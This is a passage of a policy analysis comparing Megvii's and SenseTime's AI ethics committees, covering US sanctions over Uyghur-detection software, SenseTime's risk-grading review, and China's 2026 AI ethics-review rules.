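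The Treasury's description closely resembles the Huawei test, which had been public for a year. The State Department had already cited media reports about that test in its human rights report. The Treasury may have had other intelligence, but it did not publish any, so its statement should not count as independent confirmation. The statement also gives no date for the software, so it does not show that Megvii developed or sold it after 2019.

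The first round of sanctions came about six weeks after Megvii filed the Prospectus, and it disrupted the share sale. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks arranging the sale, began to reconsider its role, according to the Oman Observer's *Goldman evaluating role in China's Megvii IPO after US blacklist*. Megvii denied a report that it might delay the listing while it tried to get off the Entity List.

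Caixin Global reported that the Hong Kong exchange asked Megvii in November about its disclosure of the sanctions risk. These questions were narrower than the accusations against the company. An exchange asks them to protect people who buy shares, and Megvii could have satisfied it by describing the risk more fully, without changing a product or showing that the ethics committee worked. The exchange later let the listing go ahead, according to two people close to the deal quoted in GlobalCapital's *US blacklisted-Megvii wins approval for Hong Kong IPO*, but Megvii let the application lapse in February 2020. Neither the approval nor the lapse is evidence about the company's ethics.

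### The covenant and a police customer

Software like the "Uyghur alert" is legal in China, according to IPVM's article on the Huawei test. A police force can therefore keep the customer covenant's promise not to use Megvii's technology illegally and still run a Uyghur alarm.

It is less clear whether the police use such tools lawfully. Human Rights Watch argued that many, and perhaps all, of the surveillance practices it had documented in Xinjiang appear to violate Chinese law. But it pointed out that China has no independent courts that could hold the government or its suppliers to account. To enforce the ban on illegal use, Megvii would have had to accuse a police customer of breaking the law, with little prospect that a judge would agree.

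The covenant also bans infringing human rights. An alarm that singles out people for police attention because they look Uyghur would breach that ban on any ordinary understanding of discrimination, even where local law permits the alarm. Megvii would then have had to end the contract, or at least switch off the function. The company has not published an example of doing either with a police customer.

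A covenant is meant to keep customers from misusing a product, but a police officer who responded to a "Uyghur alert" would have been using the software as its developers intended. Megvii could have prevented that use by removing the alert from its software, without needing a promise from the police.

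## How Megvii compares with SenseTime and other Chinese companies

Megvii's committee could at most have recommended removing the "Uyghur alert". SenseTime, another Chinese company that became known for facial recognition, says its review system can stop a product from going on sale. The two companies sold similar software to similar customers, and US officials accused both of helping to surveil Uyghurs, so comparing them helps show how much difference the power to block a product makes.

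### SenseTime's committee

SenseTime founded its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020, about five months after Megvii announced its own. The fullest account is *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* ("SenseTime AI Ethics and Governance"), SenseTime's promotional brochure from December 2025. Zhang Wang, a company vice-president, chairs the committee. Executives and outside experts approve policies and major decisions, a secretariat handles daily business, and working groups carry out individual projects.

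In 2022 SenseTime's committee answered to the board and consisted of four executives and two outside experts (SenseTime, 2022). The executives therefore had a majority. They could also help choose the outside experts, because either the board or at least two internal members nominate them, according to SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance* web page. In 2021 SenseTime had called the two outsiders "external advisors", which leaves some doubt about whether they could vote.

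SenseTime published two reports on AI ethics in 2022, and neither names the outside members of its ethics committee. Both list Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University at the head of the panel that oversaw the report, though the two professors may not have sat on the committee. Xue was an independent director of SenseTime, according to the company's *Annual Report 2021*, and Ji directed a research centre that SenseTime had founded jointly with his university. Ties like these can make an adviser less willing to criticise, though a director may also see information that a complete outsider would not.

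### One product's path through the review

Suppose a SenseTime team wants to sell a city software that searches street-camera footage for missing children. The team opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a self-assessment, which ethics staff use to give the product a risk grade. SenseTime's *Balanced Development AI Governance White Paper* (2022) defined the five grades, and its sustainability report for 2025 (SenseTime, 2026) set out how the company treats products in each grade.

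| Grade | Definition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Contains no machine learning or other AI function | No ethics review |
| E1 | Has no obvious effect on product safety, individual rights, fair markets, public security or the environment | Mainly self-assessment |
| E2 | Has an indirect or potentially important effect on any of these | Targeted assessment |
| E3 | Directly affects any of these | Strict review at every stage |
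| E4 | Breaks the law or departs from SenseTime's ethical principles | Prohibited |

The missing-children software would probably receive an E3, because it directly affects individual rights and public security. If it received an E4, the team would have to redesign or abandon it. For grades E1 to E3, ethics staff give the team a checklist for development, and the team can release the product only after it passes another review. After release, ethics staff keep checking every E3 product and some E2 products, and they can ask the team to help them question customers and users.

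SenseTime says it can use its review process to reject a proposal, halt a project or withdraw a product already in use. Megvii described no such power for its committee. SenseTime's review also applies to every AI product, whereas Megvii's committee relied on employees to report concerns and on its own monitoring. In 2021, Megvii was still exploring how to screen products at the idea stage, while SenseTime was already building an online system to do so.

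Whether SenseTime's review would stop a Uyghur alarm depends on the grade the alarm receives. The company's principles call for respect for human rights and unbiased use of technology, so the alarm ought to be an E4. But a reviewer who considered it a lawful public-security tool could grade it E3, which would let the company sell it after a strict review. The published definitions include no list of banned functions that would settle which grade applies.

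The reviewer might also never hear about the alarm. Megvii's "Uyghur alert" was one of dozens of functions in a larger product, and a sales or engineering team could truthfully describe such a product as face-recognition software for cameras. The self-assessment would need a specific question about ethnic labels.

In the white paper, SenseTime complained that users sometimes mistake a new system's temporarily poor performance for algorithmic discrimination. This remark suggests that the company was thinking mainly about a different problem. Users can make that mistake, but a Uyghur alarm would be more harmful if it performed better.

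### What the review has produced

Neither 2022 report gives the number of products SenseTime reviewed, refused or withdrew. The white paper offers one worked example of ethical design, a chess-playing robot for children, but does not mention the robot's risk grade or any changes by reviewers. The robot seems an easier case for the committee than almost any other SenseTime product.

The 2025 brochure has no such figures either, although it lists publishing reports on ethics reviews as a goal for 2026 and 2027. The ethics section of the sustainability report again describes the procedure without counting cases. Elsewhere in that report, SenseTime counts 965 research papers and more than 400 liver operations that its software helped surgeons perform, so it evidently keeps records of results it wants to publish. Without a figure for E4, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has ever used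 its strongest power.

SenseTime's ethics committee earned a certificate in January 2025 under a pilot scheme that the science ministry and the national market regulator launched together. Someone outside the company has therefore examined the committee, which is better evidence than a promotional brochure. However, certificates for management systems generally cover an organisation's procedures, not the wisdom of each decision. SenseTime was also among the first companies invited to join the pilot, and it described its role as contributing experience to a future national scheme.

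The brochure also lists many awards and a certificate from the United Nations University for SenseTime's contribution to research on AI governance. These recognise the company's methods, products or research. SenseTime does not say that any of them was for refusing a product. Such an award would be much stronger evidence that the committee had constrained the business.

### SenseTime's record on Uyghur surveillance

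In the brochure, SenseTime cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one foundation of its approach but does not mention Xinjiang. Its record there is at least as troubling as Megvii's. SenseTime openly admitted that its software was used in the region, according to the New Lines Institute's correction.

The US Commerce Department sanctioned SenseTime together with Megvii in October 2019. Later changes left only a SenseTime subsidiary on the Entity List and allowed the parent company to avoid most restrictions, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SenseTime AI Surveillance Linked to Uyghur Human Rights Abuses and U.S. Sanctions* (2021).

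The US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime on 10 December 2021, six days before it did the same to Megvii. It said that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed facial-recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs, and had advertised this ability in patent applications. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. The Treasury did not say when the software was developed, and SenseTime introduced its risk grades only in 2022, so the finding does not show that SenseTime's current ethics review failed.

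In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had sold its stake in a surveillance joint venture in Xinjiang. Foreign criticism was growing at the time, and commercial reasons may also have mattered. SenseTime's ethics committee was not responsible for the sale, because it did not exist until nine months later.

Having a better-developed ethics committee did not determine which company reached the stock market. SenseTime listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2021, less than three weeks after the Treasury's announcement, while Megvii had let its application there lapse.

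| | Megvii | SenseTime |
|---|---|---|
| Outside members | Announced in 2019, but one listed member denied joining | Two out of six in 2022 |
| What starts a review | An employee's report or the committee's own monitoring | Every new AI product |
| Power to stop a product | None described; the committee makes recommendations | Yes, according to the company |
| Published refusals | None reported by IPVM or MERICS | None in its 2022 reports or 2025 brochure |
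| Ethnicity analytics | Software passed a "Uyghur alert" test in 2018; Megvii denied designing products to label ethnic groups | The US Treasury said a subsidiary developed Uyghur recognition; SenseTime denied the accusations |

SenseTime's design is clearly better. The evidence that it has changed the company's behaviour is almost as thin as the evidence for Megvii.

### Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba

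Most large Chinese technology companies had done less than Megvii or SenseTime by June 2021, when MERICS published its review. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had issued the most detailed principles of any Chinese company in 2018. It called for AI to be "available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable", and addressed specific problems such as algorithmic transparency. The search company Baidu had principles too, and both companies had sent proposals on AI ethics to China's leaders. MERICS found that few companies had turned such commitments into concrete procedures.

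MERICS named Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk in its discussion of ethnic surveillance. All four specialised in facial recognition, whereas Baidu and Tencent had much larger businesses in search, games and advertising. Megvii depended on city systems, so it was under much more pressure than Baidu or Tencent to supply what the police wanted. The products a company depends on may therefore be a better guide to its conduct than its principles.

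Alibaba, best known for online shopping, is the most instructive case. MERICS noted that the company had developed software that could detect Uyghurs and other minorities in pictures and videos. When journalists exposed the feature in December 2020, Alibaba said that it was dismayed, that its cloud division had only tested the technology, and that it had removed ethnic labels from its products. Outsiders could not easily check the removal, but Alibaba admitted that the feature had existed and announced a specific correction. Megvii did neither when IPVM published the "Uyghur alert" test in the same month. Alibaba did not announce a technology ethics committee until September 2022.

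This comparison weakens the excuse that Megvii could not have publicly disowned Uyghur recognition. A Chinese company could do so in December 2020, at least if it was large and earned most of its money elsewhere. The comparison also suggests that press exposure can do more than an ethics committee.

### The incentives these companies share

MERICS noted that the state is the patron of China's technology companies in general, and often a major customer. The state also regulates them, so a company that refused police work could offend its regulator.

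The government's idea of ethics makes this harder. According to MERICS, China's leaders rank national security and social stability as the highest collective goods, above privacy and individual rights. They can sincerely want AI that does not harm most citizens while using it against a minority they present as a terrorist threat. A company committee could therefore work quite freely, and with official encouragement, on biased medical software or shoppers' privacy, yet find it almost impossible to discuss surveillance of Uyghurs.

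Chinese companies are under this pressure, but they have also helped shape official policy. Executives from Megvii and the online retailer JD.com sat on the science ministry's AI governance committee. MERICS also thought that many companies did not see public-security work as troubling. An ethics committee that shared this view would approve a police product without being pressured.

Public anger can change the incentives when the government is willing to act on it. In August 2019 the face-swapping app ZAO caused an outcry over privacy, and regulators quickly told its owner to make changes. But China's data-protection rules, like its approach to AI ethics, treat companies and the government differently. They restrict what companies may do with personal information and leave the government almost free to collect it for policing.

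### The 2026 ethics-review rules

China has since made ethics committees compulsory for much of the AI industry. The government published draft rules in August 2025. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported on 3 April 2026 that ten departments had issued the final version for trial use. The rules took effect immediately, and the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, has reprinted the Chinese text.

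The rules cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Companies, universities, research institutes and medical institutions are responsible for reviewing such work. They must set up ethics committees under China's general science-ethics rules of 2023, give them staff, offices and money, and protect their independence. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside review centre. At least five members must attend a full review meeting, including specialists in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law.

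The committee has to consider:

- whether the work has social or scientific value and its benefits justify the risks;
- whether the training data and design are fair, with measures against bias and discrimination;
- whether the system is robust and its users can control it;
- whether developers explain its purpose, workings and risks;
- whether records make it possible to trace responsibility;
- whether it protects private information, a separate heading that the draft did not have.

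The committee normally has 30 days to approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it. It must recheck approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) compared this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines.

A Megvii committee that followed these rules would be far more powerful than the one the company described in 2019, because it could refuse a project instead of sending advice to Yin Qi. Outsiders might not learn more, though, because the rules require committees to register with the government and send it annual reports, but not to publish those reports.

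Some projects need a second review by experts the authorities appoint. China Electronics News listed three categories: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise or guide public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems used in situations that endanger safety or health. Facial recognition is not a category of its own, and a Uyghur alarm might avoid the second review because a police officer decides how to respond to it.

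The state sets the standard. Its rules require fairness, respect for life, and obedience to China's constitution and laws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) and summarised its purpose as preventing technology from endangering lives or undermining "the Communist Party-led social order". A committee could reject a Uyghur alarm by citing the clause on discrimination, which is a firmer basis than anything in Megvii's Core Principles. But the committee would then be telling the government, which also decides what public order requires, that a police practice was discriminatory.

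The government is still working out how to apply the rules. In May 2026 it began a pilot in provinces and cities with national AI innovation zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

The rules do not name the police or exempt them. A company that develops recognition software for a police force appears to need a review, because the definition of research and development has no exception for security customers. It is less clear that a police force needs one just to use software it has bought. The Ministry of Public Security was not among the bodies that drafted the rules or those that issued the general science-ethics rules of 2023. Article 35 would let it write special rules for police technology, which would take precedence if they were consistent with the "spirit" of the general ones.
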